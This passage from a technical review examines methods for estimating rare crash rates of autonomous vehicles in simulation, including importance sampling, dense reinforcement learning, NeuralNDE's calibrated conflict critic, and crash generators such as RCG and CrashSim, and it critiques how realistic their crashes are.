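O'Kelly and colleagues look for a good sampler with the cross-entropy method, which improves it in rounds. They simulate five cars around the tested vehicle on a 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The drivers are networks trained on recordings of that road by adversarial imitation. One network drives, a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recordings, and the first is trained to make the two harder to tell apart. They train several such drivers and fit a bell curve to the 404 weights in the last layer of their networks. Each draw from the curve gives a slightly different human-like driver. Other random numbers set the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds.

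In each round, the program

1. simulates runs from the current sampler
2. keeps the most dangerous ones, such as the 1% with the lowest time to collision
3. refits the sampler so that runs like these become more probable

Leaving out a term that keeps the new sampler close to the old one, the refitting step chooses the sampler's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dangerous}}W(x_i)\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

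The importance weights make the sampler copy dangerous runs in proportion to how likely they are in the traffic model. Without them, the sampler would drift towards whatever the previous round happened to over-sample. O'Kelly and colleagues let the sampler shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01 to keep the drivers human-like.

The final sampler started the other cars in positions that boxed in the tested vehicle, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the tested vehicle's centre, fell below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, even if no crash followed. For an event with a probability of about one in 100,000, the standard error after 100,000 runs fell only from about 70% of the estimate to 45%.

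The estimates also tended to be low. O'Kelly and colleagues tested two planners at four thresholds each, and in seven of the eight cases the new sampler gave a lower probability than the largest plain sample. In two of those cases, the gap was about two and a half times its standard error. The eight results are not independent because the thresholds overlap, but we would expect low estimates from a sampler that undersamples some kinds of danger.

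For example, suppose half of the one-in-a-million crash probability comes from vans that speed up and half from cyclists who run a red light. The sampler makes the van crashes common but produces a cyclist crash only once in a million runs. In 99 out of 100 experiments of 10,000 runs, no cyclist crash occurs and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other experiment, a single cyclist crash with a weight of 0.5 makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The average over many experiments is right, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get an answer that is too low and looks precise.

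### Changing one vehicle at a time

Importance sampling gets worse as it alters more of the traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, start from a known lower limit on the variance of the estimate,

$$\sigma^2\ge P(A)^2\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal sampler and the one in use. Every altered decision adds to $D$. Say each one adds 0.05. With eight altered decisions the limit is about $0.5\,P(A)^2$, and 50 runs could be enough for a 10% standard error. With 100 altered decisions it takes at least 14,700 runs, and with 1,000 it takes more than $10^{23}$. Ten vehicles that each make one decision a second reach 1,000 decisions in under two minutes.

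Feng and colleagues therefore leave the behaviour of most traffic unchanged. They argue that few road users matter in any given crash, since 91.5% of US road deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes that involved only one or two vehicles. They model normal traffic on recordings of Michigan motorways. Every second, each vehicle either takes one of 31 accelerations or changes lane to the left or right, as often as the recorded drivers did in similar situations.

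For every manoeuvre $u$ open to a nearby vehicle in situation $s$, the program multiplies its normal probability by the chance that it leads to a crash:

$$V(u\mid s)=P(u\mid s)\,P(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

The real planner is a black box, so the chance of a crash comes from a simple stand-in based on IDM and a lane-changing rule. The program adds up $V$ over each vehicle's possible manoeuvres and picks the vehicle with the largest total, $C$. That vehicle alone draws its next manoeuvre from

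$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon\,P(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u\mid s)}{C(s)}$$

Suppose the only dangerous manoeuvre for a van in the next lane is to cut in, which drivers do once in a thousand such moments. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the van cuts in about half the time. When it does, the weight of the run is multiplied by $0.001/0.5005\approx0.002$. If the van doesn't cut in, the weight doubles. The term with $\varepsilon$ keeps every normal manoeuvre possible, so a crash that the stand-in failed to anticipate can still happen.

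This changed only about six of the 381 manoeuvres that nearby vehicles made per mile. Feng and colleagues stopped testing when the 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimate on either side, which takes about 30 crashes with plain sampling. For a rule-based planner, the number of 400-metre tests needed fell from 44 million to 87,000, a factor of 500. For a planner trained by reinforcement learning, it fell from 141 million to 23,000, a factor of 6,000.

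Calculating the weights requires a traffic model that assigns a probability to every movement. A table of 33 manoeuvres and a token model such as SMART both do this. A diffusion model is less convenient because the probabilities of its samples are not easy to compute.

### Training only on the moments that matter

The 2021 method uses the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere, although the best value depends on the situation. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, train a network to choose how often the selected vehicle should attack. They derive its reward from the variance of the crash estimate:

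$$r(x)=-\mathbb 1_A(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

Here $\mathbb 1_A$ is 1 if the tested vehicle crashes and 0 otherwise, $W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the sampler in training, and $W_b$ is its weight under the sampler that collected the data. A run without a crash scores zero. A crash with a large weight gets a large penalty, because the sampler produced it too rarely given how likely it is in the traffic model.

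In most moments nothing the traffic does could lead to a crash, so the network learns nothing from them. Dense reinforcement learning deletes these moments and joins the remaining ones together, which links the result of a run directly to the decisions that could have affected it. Liu and Feng's rarity theorem was intended for this kind of task. In a simpler experiment, a network had only to make the tested vehicle crash as often as possible. It learned to do so after 99.3% of the time steps were deleted, whereas the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

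Feng and colleagues also found that the estimated crash rate came out too low when the sampler collected its own training data. The reward is never positive, so a sampler can improve its score by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. They prevented this by collecting all the training data with a fixed sampler that attacks 1% of the time at critical moments.

| Method | What it alters | Gain over plain sampling |
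|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) | starting positions, speeds and drivers' network weights | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events |
| Naturalistic and adversarial environment (2021) | one vehicle at critical moments, by formula | 500 and 6,000 times fewer tests |
| Dense reinforcement learning, in simulation (2023) | one vehicle at critical moments, by a trained network | about 900 to 2,400 times fewer tests |
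| Dense reinforcement learning, on test tracks (2023) | the same | about 160,000 and 180,000 times fewer tests |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods, since a rarer event leaves more room for improvement and each study used different traffic. The track figures need the most caution. A real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among simulated vehicles. The evaluation took 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, whereas plain sampling would have taken over 20 million on each. To make this practical, Feng and colleagues replaced their traffic model with simpler formulas based on IDM. The car also received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so it didn't have to detect them with its own sensors.

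Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average matches what plain sampling in the same simulated traffic would give. They reasoned that traffic built entirely from recorded driving would also represent safety on real roads. By 2026, Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote that crash rates in such traffic may not match real ones, because crashes are so rare in the recordings.

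### NeuralNDE

NeuralNDE, the roundabout model that Yan and colleagues built in 2023, was designed to correct this mismatch. It has four parts.

**Behaviour network.** A transformer receives two seconds of positions and headings for up to 32 vehicles and predicts a bell curve for each vehicle's next positions, 0.4 seconds apart. For a recorded value $a$, predicted mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the training loss is

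$$L=\ln\sigma+\frac{(\mu-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

so the network does best when its uncertainty matches how much drivers really vary.

During training, a second network, the discriminator, classifies paths as simulated or recorded, and the behaviour network learns to produce paths that the discriminator classifies as recorded. This discourages the gradual drift off the road that small errors cause in long rollouts. NeuralNDE can run for an hour at a time, compared with a few seconds for many learned simulators.

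The **safety mapping network** changes predicted movements that would make two vehicles overlap in the next step. It learned from a simple rule that pushes the vehicles apart along their directions of travel, so it mostly corrects their movements by making them brake or speed up. According to Yan and colleagues, it cuts the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

The conflict critic leaves a small share of conflicts uncorrected, because correcting all of them would remove every crash. The share depends on the type of crash.

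Yan and colleagues set these shares in two stages. They begin with a single share $p_u$ for all crash types, run the simulation, and rescale the share until the crash rate is right:

$$p_u^{\text{new}}=p_u\times\frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}$$

They then adjust the share for each type $j$:

$$p_a(j)=p_u\times\frac{\text{real share of type }j}{\text{simulated share of type }j}$$

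Suppose the simulation produces five times too many crashes when the critic lets 1% of conflicts through. The next overall rate is 0.2%, adjusted for each crash type. If rear-end crashes now make up 40% of simulated crashes but only 20% of real ones, the critic halves the rate for rear-end conflicts to 0.1%. If side-on crashes make up 25% of simulated crashes but 50% of real ones, it doubles the rate for side-on conflicts to 0.4%.

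Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the model produced $1.25\times10^{-4}$ crashes per kilometre, compared with a real rate of $1.21\times10^{-4}$. The real rate equals about 195 crashes per million miles, far above the average for American roads, because the roundabout had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan.

### Fitted matches and independent checks

The crash rates agree closely, but the critic was adjusted until they did, and the mix of crash types was fitted in the same way. These matches show that the calibration works, but they aren't evidence that the model can predict a crash rate it hasn't been given.

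| Statistic | How the model came to match it |
|---|---|
| Crash rate, crash types | fitted directly |
| Speeds, gaps, yielding | learned from recordings of the same roundabout |
| Distances and timing in near misses | not a calibration target, but the same roundabout |
| Crash severity | not a calibration target; compared with police reports |

Near misses are the more useful check. Yan and colleagues compared simulated and real traffic on how close vehicles came to one another and on post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. The simulated distributions were close to the real ones, although the researchers had not tuned the critic to match them. The recordings contain many close encounters, so this is good evidence that the model represents risky driving at that roundabout up to the last moment before a crash.

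Severity is a weaker check than it looks because Yan and colleagues calculate it from the vehicles' speeds at impact. A model with realistic speeds for that roundabout and the right mix of crash types would probably get severity roughly right, whatever caused its crashes.

The main doubt about NeuralNDE is whether its crashes have realistic causes. They begin as conflicts that the behaviour network produces, and its excessive crash rate without correction shows that many of these conflicts come from the network's errors. The critic reduces the number of crashes to the real level without checking whether a person would have made the same mistakes. Yan and colleagues compare three simulated crashes with camera footage of real ones: a driver who fails to give way, one who drifts into the next lane, and one who runs into a stopped car. The simulated crashes look like the real ones, but three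 chosen examples can't show how many of the other simulated crashes are realistic.

The shares of conflicts that become crashes are right for a roundabout in which the model drives every vehicle. If an autonomous vehicle is added and drives differently from the people in the recordings, the behaviour network may produce more conflicts and, because the shares are fixed, more crashes. A rise like the one SMART showed in ReactSim-Bench would make a planner look more dangerous than it is. Yan and colleagues note that people may also drive differently around an autonomous vehicle, and that the model may need further work to account for this.

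### Moving to places without crash records

To calibrate the critic, a developer needs to know how often and in what ways vehicles crash at the simulated location. Yan and colleagues had five years of police reports for one busy roundabout. They also trained NeuralNDE on a roundabout in Germany, but checked only normal driving there. In a further test, they joined a roundabout to a four-way junction and tried to match traffic generated by SUMO, a conventional simulator. This showed that the parts can be connected, but did not test whether the model reproduces real crashes at either junction.

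Later work by the same group, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), generates crashes from explicit causes, which should be easier to transfer. The open-source simulator defines each dangerous event by a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end crash may become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 m/s slower. Calibration changes the probability but not the behaviour.

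Liu and colleagues base their version on human error. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for some time. In the left turn, the van's driver might fail to notice the turning car for two seconds and continue at full speed. If a model instead draws a new action at every step, long lapses become far too rare, and giving each lapse a duration avoids this. Simulating the lapses also means that a crash has a known cause.

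The developers then rescale the errors to match crash records. Let $R_k$ be the real rate of crash type $k$ and $A_{k,i}$ the rate at which error $i$ causes it in simulation. They choose factors $I_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_k\left|\sum_i A_{k,i}I_i-R_k\right|,\qquad 0.5<I_i<2$$

After each adjustment they run the simulation again and repeat, because doubling an error doubles its crashes only approximately.

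*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), states that the error probabilities were calibrated to match the crash rate, types and locations in those records. The agreement is therefore fitted, as it was for NeuralNDE, although Part II presents it as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. Liu and colleagues also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation.

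It is hard to choose a target crash rate for a new place such as Mcity. Mcity is a closed site, so it has no crash history, and Liu and colleagues used the rate for an average driver. That rate is probably too low, because it includes long stretches of open road, while Mcity has six signalised junctions and three roundabouts in a small area. The real roundabout in NeuralNDE had 65 times the average rate, but it was exceptionally bad, so multiplying by 65 would be too large a correction.

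A better test would be to calibrate the errors on some of a city's junctions, then predict the crash rates at the others. If the predictions were accurate, the same errors could be used where crash records are missing. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) already transfers crash patterns to ordinary driving scenes, but this helps choose what kind of crash to simulate rather than how often it should happen.

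The closer a planner's crash rate is to the human rate, the more accurate the frequencies need to be. In the Mcity simulation, Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Even if errors in the traffic model had inflated this tenfold, the software would still crash about a hundred times as often as a human driver. At that rate, plain sampling would have collected 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. The test was still useful because it revealed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. Importance sampling is needed for planners that crash about as rarely as people do, and for those planners a twofold error in the traffic model could change whether they appear safer than human drivers.

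## The case for learning from recorded crashes

The methods described so far take their motion from models that learned almost entirely from ordinary driving. A few also use crash records. NeuralNDE uses them to set how often conflicts end in crashes, and CrashDojo uses them to choose a manoeuvre. Some researchers think this isn't enough. A search through ordinary driving can find a path on which the van hits the turning car, but they doubt it can reveal what drivers do in the last seconds before a crash. They think a model has to learn this from recorded crashes.

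In October 2026, Peng, Guo and colleagues presented a crash generator called CrashSim in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. In the real crashes they examined, drivers tended to brake harder as the collision came closer. In crashes generated by STRIVE and by LD-scene, a guided diffusion method, the adversary was mostly still accelerating during the last four seconds. A planner trained or scored only against such adversaries rarely encounters a driver who notices the danger and brakes too late.

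### Building crashes from near misses

Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested whether data from ordinary driving can replace crash records. They built artificial rear-end crashes from highD, which contains drone recordings of everyday traffic on German motorways, and from near misses in SHRP-2, an American study of volunteer drivers. In both cases they assumed that the driver behind was asleep and never braked. They then compared the results with real motorway crashes from GIDAS, a German database of crashes that experts have reconstructed.

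Impact speeds in the artificial crashes differed substantially from those in 46 real crashes, even though the driver behind had not braked in the real crashes either. The artificial crashes also included far fewer cases of a fast car catching up with a slower one that it had not been following. Crashes built from near misses resembled real ones in time to collision before impact. Olleja and colleagues conclude that using near misses requires great care, and that crashes made from small amounts of everyday driving are "not of much use" for assessing emergency braking systems. This is good evidence against using a simple generator for motorway crashes, but it doesn't show how a learned traffic model would have performed.

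A sleeping driver is the worst case. Researchers can instead remove the driver's real reaction from a near miss and put in a model of where drivers look and how fast they respond. Suppose one car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and both brake at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes to a stop and the driver behind responds after $t$ seconds, the final gap in metres is

$$20-15t$$

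A driver who responds after one second stops with five metres to spare. If the driver is looking at a phone and needs half a second longer, the cars collide at about 5.5 m/s. A sleeping driver hits the stopped car at the full 15 m/s. The same near miss can therefore produce no crash, a mild one or a severe one, depending on the assumed lapse.

Near misses are a poor guide to how often such lapses contribute to crashes. *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data* reports that unsafe driving combined with momentary inattention contributed to over 25% of crashes but only 5% of near misses. This is probably partly because a near miss, by definition, involves a rapid evasive manoeuvre, which a driver who isn't looking is less likely to make. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also warns that near misses may differ from crashes in type, contributing factors and how drivers avoid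 them.

It is also unclear how close a near miss has to be before it indicates danger. Li and colleagues find no consensus on what a time to collision between 1 and 2.5 seconds means, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a statistical alternative that fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends it to the point of contact. This method estimates crash risk but doesn't produce motion for a traffic agent to follow.

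### What crash records contain

Reports by police and investigators cover many crashes but describe them in words. *AccidentSim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the road type, impact speeds, directions of travel and point of collision from reports in an American crash survey. Reports like these don't give the vehicles' positions over time, so a program has to choose lanes on a map and invent the paths that lead to the impact.

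Event data recorders, the black boxes in cars, take measurements in the seconds before a crash, but often only one to five times a second. At 15 m/s, a car travels 3 to 15 metres between readings. Dashcams and street cameras show the motion continuously, but software has to estimate distances from the picture. Instrumented cars provide the most detail, and their video can show whether the driver was looking at the road.

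| Collection | Crashes | Near misses | Source of the motion | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | 68 | 760 | radar and motion sensors in about 100 cars | most paths can't be reconstructed |
| SHRP-2 | 1,549 | 2,705 | similar sensors in the cars of 3,247 drivers | restricted access |
| GIDAS, crashes with paths | 9,729 by February 2018 | – | experts' reconstructions | covers at most five seconds before impact |
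| TADS | about 1,000 videos | – | street cameras | no measured positions |

The 100-Car study recorded drivers around Washington, DC, over a year and about two million miles. It counted any physical contact as a crash. Jiao's *Trajectory reconstruction of crashes and near-crashes from 100-Car NDS time-series data* reports that 75% of the single-vehicle crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes. Jiao could reconstruct the paths and identify the other vehicle in only 11 of the 68 crashes and 169 of the 760 near misses, because sensor readings were missing or inaccurate and it was often unclear which vehicle on the radar was involved.

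A few drivers can also dominate such a small collection. In *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), people aged 18 to 22 were 20% of the drivers but had 35% of the crashes and near misses.

SHRP-2 is much larger, with about 35 million vehicle miles according to NOCoE's *Overview*, a summary from an American centre for traffic operations. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers found the crashes by running a dozen detection programs on 5.5 million trips and checking the results by hand. The program with the highest share of correct detections looked for strong deceleration. These programs would probably not have detected a near miss in which two inattentive drivers avoided each other by luck, without braking or swerving. Cameras filmed each driver's face and hands, and *SynSHRP2* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues,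 2025) reports that privacy concerns restrict public access to the recordings, so most developers can't simply train on them.

### RCG: choosing adversaries that resemble unsafe drivers

*RCG* uses crash videos to change how a search chooses the adversary's path. CAT scores its 32 candidate paths by probability and collision, while RCG searches for a path that comes close to the tested vehicle and resembles unsafe human driving.

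RCG uses about 144 crashes from TADS, involving 385 road users, after excluding videos that were hard to track, began too late or showed unavoidable collisions. Vision software estimated each road user's path. People then labelled every manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe, according to whether it had made the situation more dangerous. Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 were for making no manoeuvre, as when a cyclist kept going without reacting. Failing to act was therefore the most common dangerous behaviour, although nothing in a search for collisions particularly favours it.

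These 385 paths are too few to train a large network, so most of the training uses ordinary Waymo logs:

1. A modified MTR compresses each complete path, together with the surrounding traffic, into a code from which it can reconstruct the path. It receives no map, because crash videos don't come with reliable ones.
2. A program scores the danger of what the road user did and subtracts the danger if they had carried on in their lane at constant speed. A negative result counts as safe behaviour, a positive one as unsafe, and a result near zero as neutral.
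3. Further training moves codes with the same label closer together.
4. A small add-on to the network then learns from the crash videos, while the rest stays fixed. When the developers retrained the whole network, it memorised the examples.

The main part of the loss in the third step is

$$L=-\sum_i\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{i^+}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot v_{i^+}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $v_i$ is the code of path $i$, scaled to length 1, and $i^+$ runs over the $N_i$ other paths in the batch with the same label. The product $v_i\cdot v_j$ is 1 for identical codes. With $\tau=0.05$, a path with similarity 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with similarity 0.7, so training concentrates on close neighbours.

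To choose an adversary, RCG first narrows the 32 candidates to the six that come closest to the tested vehicle's recent drives. From these, it picks the one whose code has the smallest average distance to its 15 nearest unsafe examples. These examples appear to come from driving logs. If so, the crash videos affect the choice only by reshaping the codes.

The developers also added RCG to SEAL, their earlier generator, whose adversary can adapt during a run. They trained drivers against each kind of adversary and averaged the results over seven sets of test scenes:

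| Adversaries in training | Off road | Crashes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| CAT | 34.7% | 28.5% | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 31.0% | 28.6% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG, without crash videos | 30.9% | 30.7% | 38.4% |
| SEAL with RCG | 26.5% | 30.7% | 42.8% |

The published 9.2% improvement is relative, and amounts to three or four percentage points. The crash videos seem to matter, since RCG was no better than SEAL alone without them. But the crash rate was still 30.7% with them, and the benefit came from drivers staying on the road more often. RCG did at least as well as the method it modified in all seven sets of scenes, so the improvement is less likely to be pure chance, though results varied considerably between training runs.

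The evidence that the adversaries crash as people do is weaker. RCG brought the accelerations of SEAL's adversaries closer to those of the recorded drivers they replaced, but those drivers weren't crashing. It also produced more glancing impacts and fewer side-on ones, which its developers consider closer to the crashes in TADS. The codes only weakly separate safe from unsafe behaviour. A simple classifier that used them to predict the three labels was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% before training on crashes and about 33% for guessing.

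### A compact space of crash types

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, try to learn more from each crash by describing it with only seven numbers: the other vehicle's position relative to the tested vehicle (two numbers), its relative heading (two), the difference in speed, and both speeds. A variational autoencoder, the kind of network that STRIVE uses, learns from crashes alone to compress these into five numbers. In this five-dimensional space, front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes form separate clusters.

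An ordinary motion predictor drives the traffic until it predicts a situation close to the chosen cluster. The program then changes the predictor's weights in 30 small steps, much as Dyro and colleagues do, but it aims for a particular type of crash. For target cluster $k$, it minimises

$$D_k-w\log\frac{e^{-D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j}},\qquad D_j=\tfrac12\lVert\mu-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the code of the predicted situation, $\mu_j$ the centre of cluster $j$, and $w$ a weight. Suppose $D$ is 0.5 for a left sideswipe, 2 for a right sideswipe and 3 for a front impact. The fraction for a left sideswipe is then 0.77. The first term pulls the situation towards the target cluster, and the second keeps it from drifting towards another type.

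On one-way roads, the new method produced targeted left sideswipes in 14.7% of runs and targeted right sideswipes in 11.0%, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for a method that chose the most dangerous of the predictor's existing candidates. It did worse on front impacts, producing them in 0.6% of runs compared with 1.6%. At intersections, it produced more of all three types than the comparison method, at rates between 3.5% and 5.9%.

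Despite the title, these experiments used no recorded human crashes. For one-way roads, Lu and colleagues made 7,000 crash states of each type by combining highD vehicles that had been on the motorway at different times. For intersections, they ran a motion predictor until its vehicles collided, and collected 7,000 states of each type. Most of these collisions are probably model errors, so the method may learn to reproduce the faults that crash data should correct.

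The generated crashes mostly resembled this synthetic data more closely than the comparison method's did. This is evidence that the method can target a given pattern, but not that human drivers crash that way. Lu and colleagues plan to use realistic accident data and longer sequences. Longer sequences matter because whether a driver braked late or never looked can't be determined from seven numbers at one moment.

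### CrashSim: copying the timing of a real crash

CrashSim represents that sequence directly by dividing a crash into four stages: the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, takes emergency action and collides. Its examples come from reconstructed SHRP-2 crashes and near misses. Peng and colleagues call the library small-scale but don't state in the main text how many crashes it contains.

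A program assigns the stages from the vehicles' motion. Risk awareness begins at the first step $j$ when

$$\text{TTC}_j\le\tau\quad\text{or}\quad c_j\ge\gamma\quad\text{or}\quad d_j\le\alpha d_0$$

where TTC is the time to collision, $c$ the closing speed, $d$ the distance between the vehicles and $d_0$ their initial distance. The emergency response begins when a separate set of thresholds for danger is met and the driver brakes beyond a set rate, or when the driver brakes very hard regardless.

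The label "risk awareness" therefore describes the situation, not the driver's mind. A driver looking at a phone enters this stage once the time to collision is short enough. The method can copy a late reaction, but it can't distinguish a driver who looked away from one who saw the danger and misjudged it.

To turn an ordinary nuScenes scene into a crash, CrashSim takes these steps:

1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, examines an overhead image and a description of the scene, along with statistics on real crash types. It picks a vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre.
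2. A search finds a similar event in the library, first by one of 16 interaction types, then by event, and finally by an eight-second extract whose first two seconds match the vehicle's recent motion. If no match is good enough, the generator gets no crash to copy.
3. The program transfers the remaining six seconds to the new scene as a series of distances and changes of heading.
4. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving generates the traffic, while guidance pulls the chosen vehicle towards the transferred path and its timing.

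Suppose a driver in the library covered 5, 5, 4.6 and 3.8 metres in successive half-seconds. The van in the left turn gets the same distances from its own starting point, so it holds 10 m/s for a second and then slows to an average of 7.6 m/s. The guidance also penalises errors in timing:

$$J_{\text{stage}}=w_r(t_{\text{risk}}-t^*_{\text{risk}})^2+w_m(t_{\text{emg}}-t^*_{\text{emg}})^2+w_c(t_{\text{col}}-t^*_{\text{col}})^2+\dots$$

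The starred times are those of the recorded event, and each $w$ is a weight. Further terms keep the stages in order and penalize shortening the time between the emergency response and the impact.

The emergency response made up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when CrashSim ran without the library of recorded events, so the library closed half the gap. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to move between five broad categories to match the real mix exactly, compared with 28% when GPT-4o did not choose the vehicle and manoeuvre. Lane-change crashes were still too common, because nuScenes contains many cars in neighbouring lanes.

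Both comparisons are partly circular. CrashSim copies its timing from the SHRP-2 reconstructions and is then judged against them, and GPT-4o received statistics on the crash types it was supposed to match. A test on crashes from another collection, such as GIDAS, would be more convincing. The experiment without the library is still useful because it shows that a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving doesn't produce enough emergency braking by itself.

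### Objections and replies

Recorded crashes are not a random sample of all crashes. Police miss many minor ones, GIDAS covers two German cities and their surroundings, and street cameras record only the places where they are installed. RCG narrowed its sample further by removing unavoidable crashes, in order to focus on how people act as danger develops. CrashSim uses national statistics to correct the mix of crash types, but this can't correct a bias within a type. For example, if the recorded rear-end crashes are mostly slow, including the right number of them won't add fast ones.

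Errors in the reconstructed paths are a more manageable problem, since none of the three methods replays a recorded crash unchanged. In RCG, the adversary's motion comes from a predictor trained on Waymo logs. A bad depth estimate in a video can therefore lead to a poor choice among the predictor's candidate paths, but it can't add an impossible one. CrashSim copies recorded motion more directly and cleans it up with its diffusion model, along with a formula for a car's steering and penalties for leaving the road. This should remove a sudden jump in position, but not a plausible error, such as braking that starts half a second too late.

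The shortage of examples is harder to solve. If RCG's 144 crashes were spread evenly over CrashSim's 16 types, there would be nine of each. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (2026) lists learning emergency behaviour from limited data and keeping the motion physically possible as the field's two unsolved problems. RCG deals with the shortage by learning most of its representation from ordinary driving. Peng and colleagues argue that retrieval needs only one suitable event for each new scene, and they used their library to generate over 4,000 crashes and near misses. But these scenes reuse the reactions of the drivers in the library, so they add few new ways of reacting even though they cover many new streets.

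Finally, people drove the vehicles in these recordings, and drivers may respond differently to an autonomous vehicle that hesitates halfway through a turn. Lu and colleagues answer that autonomous vehicles have had few accidents, while records of human crashes keep growing. This is a good reason to start with human crashes, but it doesn't show that drivers would behave the same way around autonomous vehicles. That is most plausible for lapses that don't depend on the other vehicle, such as a glance at a phone, and least plausible for reactions to the other vehicle.

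CrashSim is further limited because it plans each crash around the tested vehicle's logged path and only then lets a new planner drive. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work. To test the transfer directly, researchers could compare how other drivers braked in crashes with Waymo's driverless cars and in similar crashes with human drivers.

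## Whether generated crashes are realistic and avoidable

A generated crash helps engineers fix a planner if a person might have caused it and a competent driver could have prevented it. Researchers disagree about how to check either condition, and several of the checks in use can't distinguish human crashes from artificial ones.

### A test that real crashes would fail

Several groups call a crash realistic if a model of ordinary driving gives the motion a high probability. SaFeR's adversary can choose only from the 20 most probable movements, all of which Cui and colleagues describe as "inherently realistic". STRIVE and CAT favour probable motion as well. But these driving models learned from recordings with almost no crashes, so they would also give many real crashes a low probability. A developer who accepts only probable motion will reject those crashes and keep the ones that look most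 like uneventful driving.

Two vehicles can crash even when each one's motion is ordinary. For example, a van may hold 10 m/s through a green light while a car turns left across its lane at 5 m/s. Neither motion is unusual by itself, and the vehicles crash because of their timing, so an adversary doesn't need strange manoeuvres to cause a crash. But a model that receives both positions should assign a low probability to the van keeping its speed, because recorded drivers brake for a car across their lane. If the developer hides the turning car from the model, the van's motion becomes probable again, but the score can't show whether the van reacted as a person would.

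A model that underestimates the probability of crashes can also rank them wrongly. This matters because defenders can argue that all crashes are improbable, so a search only needs to find the least improbable one. In the earlier example, the model gave a two-second lapse a probability of one in 100 million when the true figure was 1%. Suppose one driver in 10,000 speeds up to get past the turning car, and the model has this probability right. The lapse is really 100 times as common as the speeding up, but the model gives it a probability 10,000 times lower. A search that uses the model's ranking will test the planner against the driver who speeds up instead of the more common driver who has a lapse.

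The best reply is to use evidence from outside the model. CrashDojo and CrashSim use crash statistics to choose the kind of conflict, so a crash can't count as realistic only because the traffic model gives it a high probability. The statistics record that a driver changed lanes into another car, but not how late that driver braked. The motion in the final seconds still comes largely from a model of ordinary driving or, in CrashSim's case, from a small library of recorded events.

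### What the realism measures miss

The simplest check that doesn't use a model's probabilities is a limit on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator called CARS and counts a moment as infeasible if the adversary's acceleration exceeds 7 m/s² forwards or backwards or 3 m/s² sideways, or if its jerk exceeds 12.65 m/s³. STRIVE's adversaries broke these limits 36.4% of the time, Safe-Sim's 12.9% and CARS's 0.04%.

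These figures depend on where the limits are set. CrashDojo allows sideways acceleration of up to 4 m/s², so a swerve at 3.5 m/s² passes there but fails in CARS. One of the human reference drivers in UN vehicle rules brakes at 7.6 m/s², which would count as infeasible if an adversary did it. CrashDojo allows only 10 m/s³ of jerk, but jerk is hard to measure. Xiao and colleagues calculate that centimetre errors in positions recorded ten times a second can produce a false jerk of about 20 m/s³ in perfectly smooth motion, so they smooth every path first. Limits on acceleration and jerk also don't rule out a van that accelerates gently into the side of a car for four seconds, which no attentive driver would do.

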